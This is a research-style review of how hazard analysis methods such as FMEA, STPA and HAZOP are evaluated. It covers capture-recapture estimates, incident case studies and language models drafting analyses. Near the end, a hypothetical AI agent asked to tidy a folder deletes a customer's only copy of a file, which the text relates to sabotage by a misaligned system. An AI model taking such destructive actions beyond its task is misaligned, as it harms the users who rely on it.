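Shebl concludes that FMEA is not a reliable way to identify or score failures, although it helps a team understand a process. If two competent teams name different top risks, a hospital can't tell where to spend its money. Potts and colleagues partly agree. They say that different participants should produce largely similar results, because the structure of these methods is supposed to limit the effect of personal judgement. But they also regard some variation as normal, and recommend combining several methods with evidence from past incidents.

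Disagreement does less damage when one team lists a hazard that another leaves out. The other team has usually overlooked the hazard rather than rejected it, so the two lists can be combined. In Shebl's study, the second team raised the number of distinct failure modes from 50 to about 80. Its analysis took seven people six hours each, and some of the failures it added were among the five it ranked most serious. A second analysis is therefore probably worth doing wherever the first was.

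Scores can't be combined so easily. If one team expects an accident every 500 years and another every seven million, as happened with the lorry's unloading arm, an average of the two means little. The teams have to compare their assumptions, which cut the ratio for the 10-inch pipe from 20,000 to six. It therefore makes sense for teams to list hazards separately, so that they don't copy each other's omissions, and to discuss the scores together afterwards.

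Running several analyses is not standard practice, even where hazard analysis is well established. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025), 49 used one method and 12 used two. But a second method may not bring in new people, and in the hospitals, new people found the additional hazards.

A second team is also less useful if it overlooks the same hazards as the first. Neither hospital team listed doses that staff forget to give, although Shebl and colleagues found that these were the most common type of failure in the hospitals' incident reports on the two drugs.

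## Estimating the hazards that every analysis missed

Only the hospitals' incident reports revealed that the hospital teams had overlooked forgotten doses. A new system has no such reports, and *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) points out that even a system at the end of its life may have hazards that never caused an accident. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) states that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees a complete list of hazards. Following a system through its whole life would help show what the analysts missed, but *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes such studies as difficult to conduct, so researchers often compare methods with each other instead.

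They have several substitutes for the complete list, and each can make an analysis look better than it is:

| Measure | What the researchers count | What inflates it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled recall | Share of all findings in the study | Few analysts, or analysts who overlook the same things |
| Checklist coverage | Share of the listed types of cause with at least one finding | A checklist taken from the method itself |
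| Recall of an expert list | Share of the experts' hazards | Experts who list only familiar hazards, or an analyst who has seen the list |
| Recall of planted hazards | Share of the hazards that researchers put into the design | Planted hazards that are easier to find than natural ones |
| Design changes | Changes that engineers make because of the analysis | Trivial changes, and changes they had already planned |

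Pooled recall divides the number of flaws one analysis found by the number that all the analyses found together, so it can overstate performance if they all missed some. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten language models searched for 95 known software security flaws. The best model found 65 (68%) in four runs, and all ten models together found 84 in forty runs. Researchers who didn't know about the other 11 would have divided by 84 and reported 77% for the best model.

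An analysis can reach 100% checklist coverage without finding any hazards that are hard to spot. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA by a language model in which all 156 unsafe control actions have a linked hazard and a safety constraint. The software creates one slot for each combination of controller, action and type, then derives a constraint for each slot in use, so the paper rightly calls this chain "closed by construction". The model marked none of the 156 slots as not applicable, so it may not have assessed them critically.

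Checking a hazard analysis against a list from experts can make the analysis look better or worse than it is. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016), an analyst applied HAZOP guide words to diagrams of a robot's use and found every hazard from an earlier workshop with robotics experts. But a safety analyst had also taken part in that workshop, so the perfect recall is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. The HAZOP also found that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency, which the workshop had not mentioned. If the researchers had treated the workshop's list as complete, they would have counted this useful finding as a false alarm.

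Design changes are the closest measure of what a company wants from hazard analysis, but they depend on how willing the engineers are to act as well as on what the analysts found.

### From two lists to an estimated total

Capture-recapture estimates how many hazards are missing from every list, which none of these measures does. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In hazard analysis, the hazards on the first team's list are treated as the marked ones.

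Suppose the first team finds n1 hazards, the second finds n2, and m are on both lists. If the second team is as likely to find a hazard that the first team found as any other hazard, it will find about the same share of the first team's list as of all N hazards:

m / n1 = n2 / N, and therefore N = n1 × n2 / m

In an invented example, one team lists 40 hazards and a second team lists 50, with 20 in common. Together they list 70 distinct hazards, of which 29% are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it presumably found half of all hazards. Since it found 50, the estimated total is 100, which leaves an estimated 30 that neither team found.

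The formula tends to overshoot when lists are short, and it fails completely when they have nothing in common. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 51 / 21 − 1 ≈ 99

Even if every assumption holds, chance alone gives the estimate a wide margin of error. The usual 95% interval for the total in this example runs from about 76 to 121 hazards, so the teams may have missed as few as six or as many as 51.

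### Easy hazards, shared habits and strict matching

Some hazards are easier to find than others, contrary to the assumption that all are equally easy to find. Suppose ten of the 20 shared hazards are so obvious that any team would list them. Without those ten, the lists have 30 and 40 entries with ten in common, which gives 120 less obvious hazards. Adding the ten obvious ones brings the total to 130, so the teams missed 60 hazards instead of 30. An analyst could not tell from the two lists which figure is right.

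Shared training has a similar effect. Two teams that learned from the same handbook will tend to find and overlook the same hazards, and the estimate excludes any hazard that neither team would ever think of. If both teams analysing the invented car leave out the collection of training images, their lists could match exactly, and the estimated number of missed hazards would be zero. Variety among the analysts may not help much. In *HoF-Bench*, one pass by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four passes by the best model.

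Teams that specialise cause the opposite error, making the formula's total too high. If an FMEA team looks mostly at parts and an STPA team mostly at interactions, they will share few findings even if each is thorough in its own area. Comparing lists made with the same method is therefore safer.

Strict matching also inflates the estimated total. If the person comparing the two invented lists recognises only 10 of the 20 shared hazards, the estimate becomes 40 × 50 / 10 = 200. The lists then appear to contain 80 distinct hazards, which leaves an estimated 120 missed, four times as many as with all 20 matches. The same formula gives about 147 failure modes for the two hospital FMEAs, but that figure depends on 17 matches, some of them debatable.

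### How the estimates did on documents with known defects

Software inspection offers a better test, because researchers can use documents whose defects they already know. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had read requirements for systems such as a cash machine and satellite ground software. None of the descriptions mentions machine learning. Six to eight people, working separately, inspected each of the eight document versions, which had 15 to 29 known defects each.

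The defects were real mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or that developers had found later. This matters because, as Briand and colleagues report, earlier researchers had objected that artificial defects are much easier to find. Two people merged duplicate descriptions before the estimates were calculated.

Briand and colleagues then tried six estimators on every possible group of two to six inspectors. The estimates were generally too low. They wanted a typical error of at most 20% and no wildly wrong estimates, and no estimator met that standard with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, their preferred estimator was typically 27% too low, and the worst estimate from any method was 15 times the true number.

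They recommended a jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of distinct defects found and adds a fraction of those that only one inspector found. With k inspectors the fraction is (k − 1)/k, so the two invented lists would give 70 + 50 / 2 = 95. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), an earlier report on the same data, found that models allowing for unequal difficulty had a typical error of between 5% and 16% with four or five inspectors.

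In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of mistakes. According to Briand and colleagues, their inspectors looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. Separating the mistakes found by many inspectors from the rest improved the estimate, but it was still too low. Separating those found by only one inspector made it too high.

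These results suggest treating an estimate from two hazard analyses as a rough minimum, provided the matching was generous. They don't show how well the method works outside experiments. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) found that most of the software research evaluated the method, and that experience from real use was still needed.

### Two defence contractors and one set of requirements

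Such estimates are even rarer in real hazard analyses, but Caseley and colleagues describe one case. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. They worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three related safety tasks, and the other spent 350. The paper does not mention machine learning.

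An independent safety auditor matched the two hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, did so again at the end:

| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Distinct | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, the formula implied that the contractors had together missed about one hazard and that each had found 85% to 88% of the total. Caseley and colleagues thought the improvement might show that the analyses had matured.

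Another possible explanation is that the second auditor matched more generously. If that auditor had rejected ten of the 35 matches, the final lists would have contained 56 distinct hazards with an estimated total of 66, almost exactly the midway result. Some matches required judgement. One matched three of one contractor's hazards (stressful working conditions, poor training and poor technical manuals) with the other's single entry, "human error". In two of the 35 matched pairs, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Caseley and colleagues found reasonable explanations for most such differences, for example that one design used more toxic materials.

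Both contractors had competent analysts, but one overlooked excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation. At the end of the phase, the ministry told the winner about some of the hazards it might have missed. This benefit came from comparing the lists and didn't depend on the estimated total.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen failure

For a release decision, the chance that a user encounters a missed hazard may matter more than the number of missed hazards. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) notes that ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. The paper estimates the chance that the next encounter involves a new defect as s/n, where n is the number of reported encounters and s is the number of defects reported exactly once. If 200 reports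 include eight defects reported only once, the estimate is 8/200, or 4%.

They call this estimate an upper bound, but it bounds the true risk only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk in only 53% of samples.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a firmer bound on the chance that the next test will reveal a new type of failure. The bound stays valid however often a developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. The researchers tried it on records of real sessions with AI coding agents, using a language model to describe the failures and then grouping them into 538 types. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was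 below 10%.

The result depends on how finely the developer divides the failures, just as capture-recapture depends on matching. With broader types, new ones would appear less often and testing could stop sooner. The test sessions also have to represent later use, or differ from it in a known way. The larger limitation for safety is that a once-in-a-million-sessions disaster adds almost nothing to the probability. Hazard analysis is valuable largely because it can find such cases before they occur.

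### How safety researchers evaluate their methods

Few developers of hazard analysis methods attempt this kind of measurement. *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation* (Rae, Nicholson and Alexander, 2010) classified two years of papers from a system safety conference. It found a small group of observational studies with strong evaluation and a large body of guidance that nobody had evaluated. Most of the guidance papers didn't give enough information for someone else to evaluate them later.

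Alexander (2023), in *Exemplar papers for Reality-Based Safety Engineering*, distinguishes three terms that authors often confuse. Illustration shows a method on a small example, validation tries it on a realistic case in a research setting, and evaluation examines how well it works in real practice. By these definitions, the Stuttgart student experiment and the comparison on the text-to-image system were both validation. Alexander looked for a paper that illustrated a new method and acknowledged that it had done no more than that, but found no good candidate.

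He also cites two literature reviews on requirements for safety-critical systems. In one, 23% of the papers had a compelling empirical evaluation and 16% had none. In the other, half of the studies discussed an approach that no other study discussed.

Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, go further and describe safety science as stagnating for lack of empirical progress. Rae and Alexander co-wrote several of these critiques, so the agreement among them is not independent confirmation. However, the two literature reviews are by other people and reach similar conclusions.

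### A fair comparison on a machine-learning system

A study could avoid most of these problems at a manageable size. To compare FMEA with STPA, for example, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose two products with learned components. Give every team the same documents, including an account of how the developers collected the data and trained the model, and state whether that work is inside the system boundary.
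2. Have engineers who won't take part restore about ten real problems in each design that its developers had found and fixed. Some should be in the data and some in the interactions between components.
3. Recruit eight teams of three, each with a machine-learning developer, a safety engineer and someone who knows how people use the product. Each team analyses both products, one with FMEA and the other with STPA. Assign the order and the pairing of method and product at random, in equal numbers.
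4. Give both methods the same training time, with a teacher who believes in the method, and the same number of hours for analysis. Record when the team adds each entry.
5. Rewrite all entries in one format, with a hazard, a cause and a possible repair, so that the wording doesn't reveal the method. Two people then match them independently, asking whether the same repair would remove both hazards.
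6. Ask a separate panel, also unaware of the method, to remove mistaken entries and rate the severity of the rest.

The main result would be the number of serious, confirmed hazards that a team finds in the time allowed. Each method would produce four lists for each product, which is the minimum for a jackknife estimate under the standard from the NASA documents. The restored problems would help check that estimate. For example, if the estimate implies that the four STPA teams together found 90% of the hazards, but they found only six of the ten restored problems, the estimate is probably too optimistic.

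The researchers should publish the full lists and calculate the results with both strict and generous matching. If STPA does better under one rule and FMEA under the other, the study hasn't shown which method is better.

The same data could help show whether a company gains more from a second method or from a second team. Each product would have six pairs of FMEA teams, six pairs of STPA teams and 16 mixed pairs. If the mixed pairs find more of the serious hazards than either kind of same-method pair, the second method adds something that a second team using the same method would not. At 12 hours for each analysis, the teams' work would take 576 person-hours, plus training and matching. With eight teams, the study could detect only a large difference, so other researchers would need to repeat it on more products.

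## Checking analyses against accidents and incidents

Researchers can test a hazard analysis against a real accident, just as they can against a problem they put back into a design. They check whether an analysis by people who didn't know about the accident lists its cause. The hospitals' incident reports provided such a check on Shebl's two FMEA teams.

It matters that the analysts don't know about the event, because people tend to think something was easier to foresee once they know it happened (hindsight bias). Knowing the outcome also guides the search. An analyst who has read that a screw fell into a cabinet will look at what a short circuit there could do, instead of having to choose among hundreds of parts and signals. Analysis after an accident can explain it and suggest repairs, but it can't show that the method would have found the cause before the accident.

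### An emergency pump that switched itself off

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, tried such a test on a nuclear power plant's digital controls, which followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. EPRI's team described the work to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at a meeting transcribed in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

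The system pumps cooling water into the reactor in an emergency, using a turbine driven by steam. During a routine test, the operators pressed the start button and the system shut itself off. They tried two or three times with the same result. The sequence was as follows:

1. The valve that admits steam was closed but leaked, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute. The control room displayed the flow of water and not the turbine's speed, so the operators didn't know.
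2. The turbine had never slowed down enough for the control software to reset itself. A second valve, the governor valve, therefore stayed wide open when it should have closed.
3. When the operators pressed the button, the first valve began to open. A switch on that valve told the software about the start command, but only once the valve was 17% open.
4. To protect the turbine, the software closed the governor valve if the speed reached 1,000 revolutions per minute without a start command. A turbine starting from rest could not get there before the switch responded, but this one could.

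Apart from the leak, everything worked as designed, and the designers had known that valves leak.

Bruce Geddes of EPRI's team gave a block diagram of the system to John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, who worked on STPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, without telling them about the event. Three days later they gave him a list of things that could make the system misbehave. One was a delayed signal from the switch, which the plant had named as the root cause. The plant repaired the system by bypassing the switch, and an engineer who acted on that item in the list might well have done the same, so it seems fair to count it as a match.

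It is impressive that two outsiders did this in three days from a block diagram. Still, it was a single trial, and a method that finds only one cause in 20 would pass a single trial 5% of the time. Geddes also told the analysts to stop once he saw the right entry. He said their list was longer but not how long, so readers can't tell how many other entries an engineer would have had to investigate. STPA analysts consider late feedback as a standard flaw for every signal, so any STPA is likely to include some entry about delay, and the analysts deserve credit only for naming this particular switch.

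The match also depends on which cause the plant chose. It could have named the leaking valve, the missing display of turbine speed, or software that prioritized protecting the turbine over cooling the reactor. A list with any one of these might have passed the test, and the more causes an event has, the easier it is to find one of them.

EPRI picked an event in which the parts worked as intended, the kind of event STPA was made for. Geddes told the advisers that neither an FMEA of the design nor a fault tree would reveal the problem. He may be right, but the team described only the STPA analysts as working blind. Slides titled *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* list the project as a blind study of multiple methods, which makes the comparison sound fairer than it was.

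John Stetkar, one of the advisers, thought the case was too easy. He said designers of diesel generators had learned 50 years earlier to bypass this kind of protection during a start, so an engineer who knew this would have avoided the mistake. He also objected that the STPA table lists combinations of conditions and leaves a person to judge each one. With a larger system, he said, that person would lose interest by row 38. Thomas replied that the table was only half of the method and that this table could be reduced to about seven rows.

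Thomas's reply answers the second objection better than the first. The test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much STPA itself contributed. A comparison could have given an experienced turbine engineer the same diagram and the same three days, but no method.

### A dropped screw

EPRI's second event was a plain hardware failure in the control system for the pumps that supply a plant's condenser with cooling water. Two communication modules in one cabinet connected the two halves of the system. One had failed, and technicians removed it while the system was running. They dropped a screw, which shorted the backplane, the circuit board that both modules plugged into, and the second module stopped working too. Some valves at the pumps then closed, as they were designed to do without a signal, and the plant shut down.

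| Method | What the team found |
|---|---|
| FMEA of the design | Did not list a failed backplane |
| Fault tree | Losing two control components, such as both modules, could stop too many pumps |
| HAZOP | A failed backplane could disable both modules |

HAZOP's success is weak evidence here, because the team tried it to see whether another method would find an event they had already read about. They also needed a trained facilitator from Rolls-Royce to take them through it at least twice. FMEA's failure is more informative, because the analysts had about 30 years of experience with the method and a failed circuit board is the kind of fault an FMEA should list. "We could have, we should have and we would have, but we didn't," Geddes said. He added that the team had developed its examples only far enough to demonstrate the methods, so a full FMEA might have included the backplane.

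During the meeting, Stetkar noticed that the same FMEA also left out valves that open when they should stay closed, which would divert water from the pumps. A member of the team believed that the fault tree covered this. Like the second team in the hospitals, Stetkar came to the analysis fresh and added a failure mode that experienced analysts had left out.

EPRI concluded that no single method was both complete enough and affordable. It suggested using a fault tree for the plant as a whole and STPA for the digital controls. Its advisers wanted more demonstrations before it went further.

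EPRI had plenty of events to use for such a check, because it had already reviewed 322 events involving digital systems at US plants over 20 years. It could have drawn 20 of them at random and given the designs to analysts who knew nothing about what had happened. If the analysts had found the causes of 16 events, the true success rate would probably lie between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but random selection would have prevented anyone from picking events to suit a method.

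### Google's quota outage

Google has used STPA on a larger scale, to prevent outages in its services. Falzone and Sloss describe the work in a 2024 article for USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems. Their main example is a 2021 outage that began with the "rightsizer", a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota. They don't describe the program as using machine learning.

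The unsafe control action is that the rightsizer reduces a quota below what the service needs. The next step in STPA is to ask how that could happen. Google's engineers had focused on the calculation of new quotas and given much less attention to the figures on current use, which came from several data collectors through some complicated arithmetic. If those figures were too low, the rightsizer would set the quota below what the service needed, even though it was working correctly.

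In 2021 the system scheduled a quota reduction that would leave a critical service with far too little. It delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody did because the system never notified anyone of the pending change. The reduction caused a significant outage when it took effect.

The example explains STPA well but is weak evidence that STPA predicts outages. Falzone and Sloss write that the scenario with wrong usage figures "quickly jumped out" when they analysed the rightsizer, but they don't say whether they did the analysis before the outage. If they did it afterwards, hindsight may have made the scenario easy to see, and if they did it before, Google had identified the scenario and still had the outage.

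They claim more broadly that STPA has found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems, with each analysis taking a few engineer-weeks. Engineers then dealt with the scenarios through quick fixes and planned changes. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, a 2025 talk about Google Maps, Klein goes further and credits STPA with preventing major incidents, though the summary of the talk gives no count.

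Google's engineers are well placed to judge whether a scenario is realistic, and a company that redesigns software because of an analysis evidently takes it seriously. But an outage that never happened leaves no record. Of the hundreds of scenarios, some would never have occurred, existing safeguards would have caught others, and some would have been serious. Without an estimate of each share, the total is weak evidence of how many outages Google avoided.

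Fixing the hazards also makes it misleading to judge an analysis by comparing its list with later outages. Suppose a system would have ten outages over the next five years, and an analysis lists the causes of eight. If the engineers fix everything on the list, only the other two outages happen. Neither of their causes is on the list, so a very good analysis looks worthless, whereas the list would have included eight of the ten causes if the engineers had ignored it.

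A common alternative is to ask how many past incidents a measure would have prevented. *The demon of the gaps*, a blog post on software reliability, objects that this assumes reliability work reliably eliminates a class of problems, when it only makes them less likely. Hindsight is another difficulty, because the engineers answering already know which incidents they are looking for.

Use of STPA at Google seems to have spread. Google teaches it to its engineers and reports increasing success at finding problems before they cause outages. According to *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's reliability podcast The Prodcast, the company is adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software. In March 2026, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus taught a workshop, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, in which participants drew the control structure of a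 team that responds to outages. Continued use is mildly encouraging, because busy engineers would probably have dropped a method that didn't help them, but most of the people reporting on it also promote it.

Google could get much better evidence from its own services by analysing a randomly chosen group first, then comparing the number and severity of its outages with those of the others before analysing those too. Comparing the services it has already analysed with the rest wouldn't work as well, because it started with some of the most complex ones.

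### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the report of the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Unlike the pump and the rightsizer, the car had to recognise what was around it, which developers normally use machine learning to do.

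According to BTW Media, the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, each time discarding useful information about her earlier movement. It did not determine that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was streaming a television programme on a phone. ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* notes that the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched off while Uber's system was driving.

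The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It named three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of the operators
- no adequate way of dealing with operators who come to trust the automation too much

The first of these is about as close as an official investigation comes to blaming an accident on poor hazard analysis. The NTSB also told the federal road safety regulator that companies testing automated vehicles on public roads needed requirements for managing safety risks. Arizona provided hardly any oversight. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's committee on self-driving vehicles met only twice, and that Uber's cars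 in Tempe had been in a number of earlier crashes.

The investigators reached this judgement knowing how the crash happened, so it doesn't show which method would have helped. Any reasonable analysis would probably have listed an operator who stops paying attention. In an STPA, analysts would treat the operator as a controller and examine when they might fail to brake, and an FMEA could have a row for the same failure. For this hazard, whether a company does an analysis and acts on it matters more than which method it uses.

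The discarded tracking information is a better test of a method because it is much less obvious. The invented car has a similar flaw, since its frame count resets whenever the wiper hides a pedestrian. An analyst can easily describe either flaw as an STPA loss scenario after learning about it, but we can't tell from the crash whether an analyst at Uber would have thought of the tracking flaw in 2017.

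Later studies of the crash can't either. In 2019 Stanton applied several accident analysis methods to it for the RAC Foundation, a British transport charity. One was CAST, which investigates accidents using the same theory of control as STPA. Stanton rated the methods on methodological and practical criteria and drew up possible recommendations. The comparison helps an investigator choose a method, but everyone who applied the methods already knew the outcome.

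### Hazards that people had foreseen

In all three cases where the design included safeguards, somebody had foreseen the basic hazard. The designers of the turbine knew that valves leak, so they added a function to stop it from turning too fast. Google's engineers knew that a new quota could be wrong, so they added a delay. Uber presumably put an operator in the car because its software could fail. The turbine's safeguard caused the shutdown, and the other two didn't work when they were needed.

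| Event | Hazard the designers had considered | Safeguard | What went wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency pump | Steam leaks and the turbine turns | Close the governor valve at 1,000 revolutions per minute | It also did so during a genuine start |
| Rightsizer | The new quota is too small | Wait several weeks | Nobody received a notice |
| Test car | The software fails to avoid a collision | A human operator | The operator was watching a phone |

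The score for an analysis therefore depends on how specific an entry has to be. The designers had already found the hazard without STPA if "the quota is too small" is enough, but not if the entry has to explain why the safeguard would fail. The stricter rule is more useful, because under the looser one a list that prevented none of the three accidents would get full marks. It also suggests that analysts should treat every safeguard as a new part of the system and ask how it could fail or do harm.

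### Using records of AI incidents

Several databases collect reports of harm from AI systems, and researchers could use them to test hazard lists for machine learning. They would need a list with a reliable date and would count only incidents that happened after it. The date is particularly important for developers' safety frameworks, because companies revise them, and a hazard added after an incident revealed it should not count as foreseen.

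Broad entries would cause the same trouble as "the quota is too small". Anthropic's policy, for example, includes sabotage by a misaligned AI system among the threats it must assess. If an AI agent asked to tidy up a folder deleted a customer's only copy of a file, a generous judge might count that as sabotage. A strict judge would look for an entry about agents that delete things without checking for a backup, which is the only one of the two entries that an engineer could have used to decide what to change.

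The risks that Lee and colleagues collected from developers at IBM would be a good first set to check against incidents, because they are fairly specific and have a publication date. In a few years, researchers could check whether that list or the AI Risk Atlas covered more of the later incidents with AI agents.

Incident records also have gaps. They contain what somebody noticed and reported, so a chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to appear than a model that gives worse medical advice to one group of patients. A listed hazard that matches no incident may be a false alarm, but it may also be a rare event, a problem that engineers fixed in time, or a harm that nobody has traced to the system.

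## Language models as hazard analysts

Many machine-learning teams lack both the time and the training for hazard analysis, but a language model can draft one in minutes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a 2025 position paper by Hong, Timperley and Kästner, argues that this help could make hazard analysis routine for ordinary software teams, even those whose products look harmless.

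Their evidence is one worked example, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help carry out a modified STPA and identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing all the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than $2.

Some entries are useful. The researchers write that they would not have thought of a chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Others aren't hazards in STPA's sense. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for example, describes a missing remedy, so a team that starts there has already chosen its solution. The researchers designed controls for three of the 50 entries, only as illustrations: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and users' inability to withdraw consent. None of these is as likely to get somebody hurt as a chatbot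 recommending a trail in dangerous conditions.

The most convincing part comes later, when they examine their own new controls and realise that nothing ensures an operator will look at the dashboard, or keep reading alerts after too many false ones. This kind of failed safeguard played a part in the Tempe crash.

Nobody counted how many of the 1,159 entries were correct or compared them with a list people had made unaided, and no outside developer tried the process. The $2 figure also excludes the time a developer would need to read the unmerged list, which is almost ten hours at 30 seconds an entry.

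### Nine models and 3,000 cases from the car industry

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 cases from HARAs that certified safety engineers had carried out in industrial projects, and kept 1,000 for testing. Every case concerns the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speed, manoeuvre and surrounding traffic vary. The cases don't mention machine learning in the car.

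A model first describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It then rates exposure (how often the situation occurs), severity and controllability. A table in ISO 26262 converts these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

SAFARI gives the model a failure mode and the resulting hazard to the vehicle, then tests whether it can describe that hazard in a particular situation. It therefore doesn't test whether a model can find a hazard that nobody has mentioned.

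Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, compared each description with the engineers' text and scored it from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 180 answers, the model's scores had rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95 with those of certified engineers.

GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored 0.97 for the people at risk, 0.63 for the physical consequence and 0.20 for the chain of events. The first score is unsurprising, because the input includes the other road user. The third is equivalent to about 1.8 out of 5, and none of the nine models scored higher. These low scores are hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' statement that the models generally do well at describing hazardous events.

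The way answers were marked may explain part of the low score. In one published example, a car travels at 40 km/h on an urban road with a slower car 33 metres ahead. The engineers' answer was that the car accelerates on a downhill road and hits the car in front. The model's answer was the same except that the road was straight. Wu and colleagues count this as an error because it leaves out important context. The model's answer did omit the 33 metres, but the printed scenario doesn't mention the slope that the engineers included.

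### How an expert list penalises a new hazard

Scoring against a reference answer is less reliable when a model comes up with something the experts didn't. In SAFARI, for example, a model could write that the driver brakes hard against the unwanted force and a lorry hits the car from behind. That accident is realistic, but the description would match the engineers' text poorly.

The same thing happens with whole lists. Suppose experts list 20 hazards and a model lists 30, of which 15 match the experts' list. Of the model's other 15, five are real hazards that the experts missed and ten are mistakes. Two thirds of the model's entries are right, but scoring them against the experts' list gives only 50%. The experts and the model each found 20 of the 25 real hazards, yet the experts score 100% because their list is the standard. If a developer tuned the model to drop the five hazards that the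 experts missed, its score would rise to 60%.

### Ratings barely better than simple rules

SAFARI is more informative about ratings, where each answer is one of a few categories. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false ones within each category and weights all categories equally, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. Wu and colleagues ran each of the nine models with two prompt styles, for 18 settings in total, and wrote a few simple rules for comparison. One rule assigns the highest severity rating whenever the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist.

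| Rating | Simple rules | Best model | Settings that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| Integrity level | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

Small errors in these ratings have large effects. In one case, a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h, a distance it would cover in about three seconds at that speed. The engineers thought most drivers could avoid the collision, so they assigned level B. The model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but rated the situation as hard to control, which raised the level to D.

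That error was on the safe side. With the ordinary prompt, the models made the opposite error 15% of the time, rating a case as QM when the engineers had given it level A, B or C. The rate rose to 41% when the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, even though a written rationale makes a rating look more trustworthy.

The engineers' ratings are judgements too. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of them and a senior engineer settled the rest, but both reviewers were checking existing answers. The hospital teams, who scored failures from scratch, agreed on none of their shared risk priority numbers. Stronger models than these nine have since come out, so the scores will become outdated sooner than this problem with the reference ratings.

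### A program that makes the model fill every slot

A model that writes freely may skip part of a method. The slot-filling tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a study from July 2026, prevents this. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure, but an ordinary program creates the slots, and the model has to fill each one or explain why it doesn't apply. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool's own design, the program created 156 slots, four for each of 39 control actions.

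Having a program build the slots is an improvement, because the model can't omit the case where a command comes late. But the program builds them from a control structure that the model wrote. If the model leaves somebody out of that structure, there are no slots for that person's actions, and the analysis still appears complete. The wording of a tool's description also affects the results. Three descriptions of the same tool, with identical components but lengths of 66, 227 and 490 words, led to 60, 48 and 80 unsafe control actions.

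The statement in a filled slot may also be false. Claude reported something unsafe in all 156 slots, but one of the actions the researchers list for such tools is distributing a finished report, and it is hard to see how someone could stop e-mailing a report too soon. A slot marked "not applicable" can also mislead. The tool entered this in eight slots where DeepSeek V3's answers broke off. It logged them as technical failures, but someone who read only the list could think the model had found no danger there.

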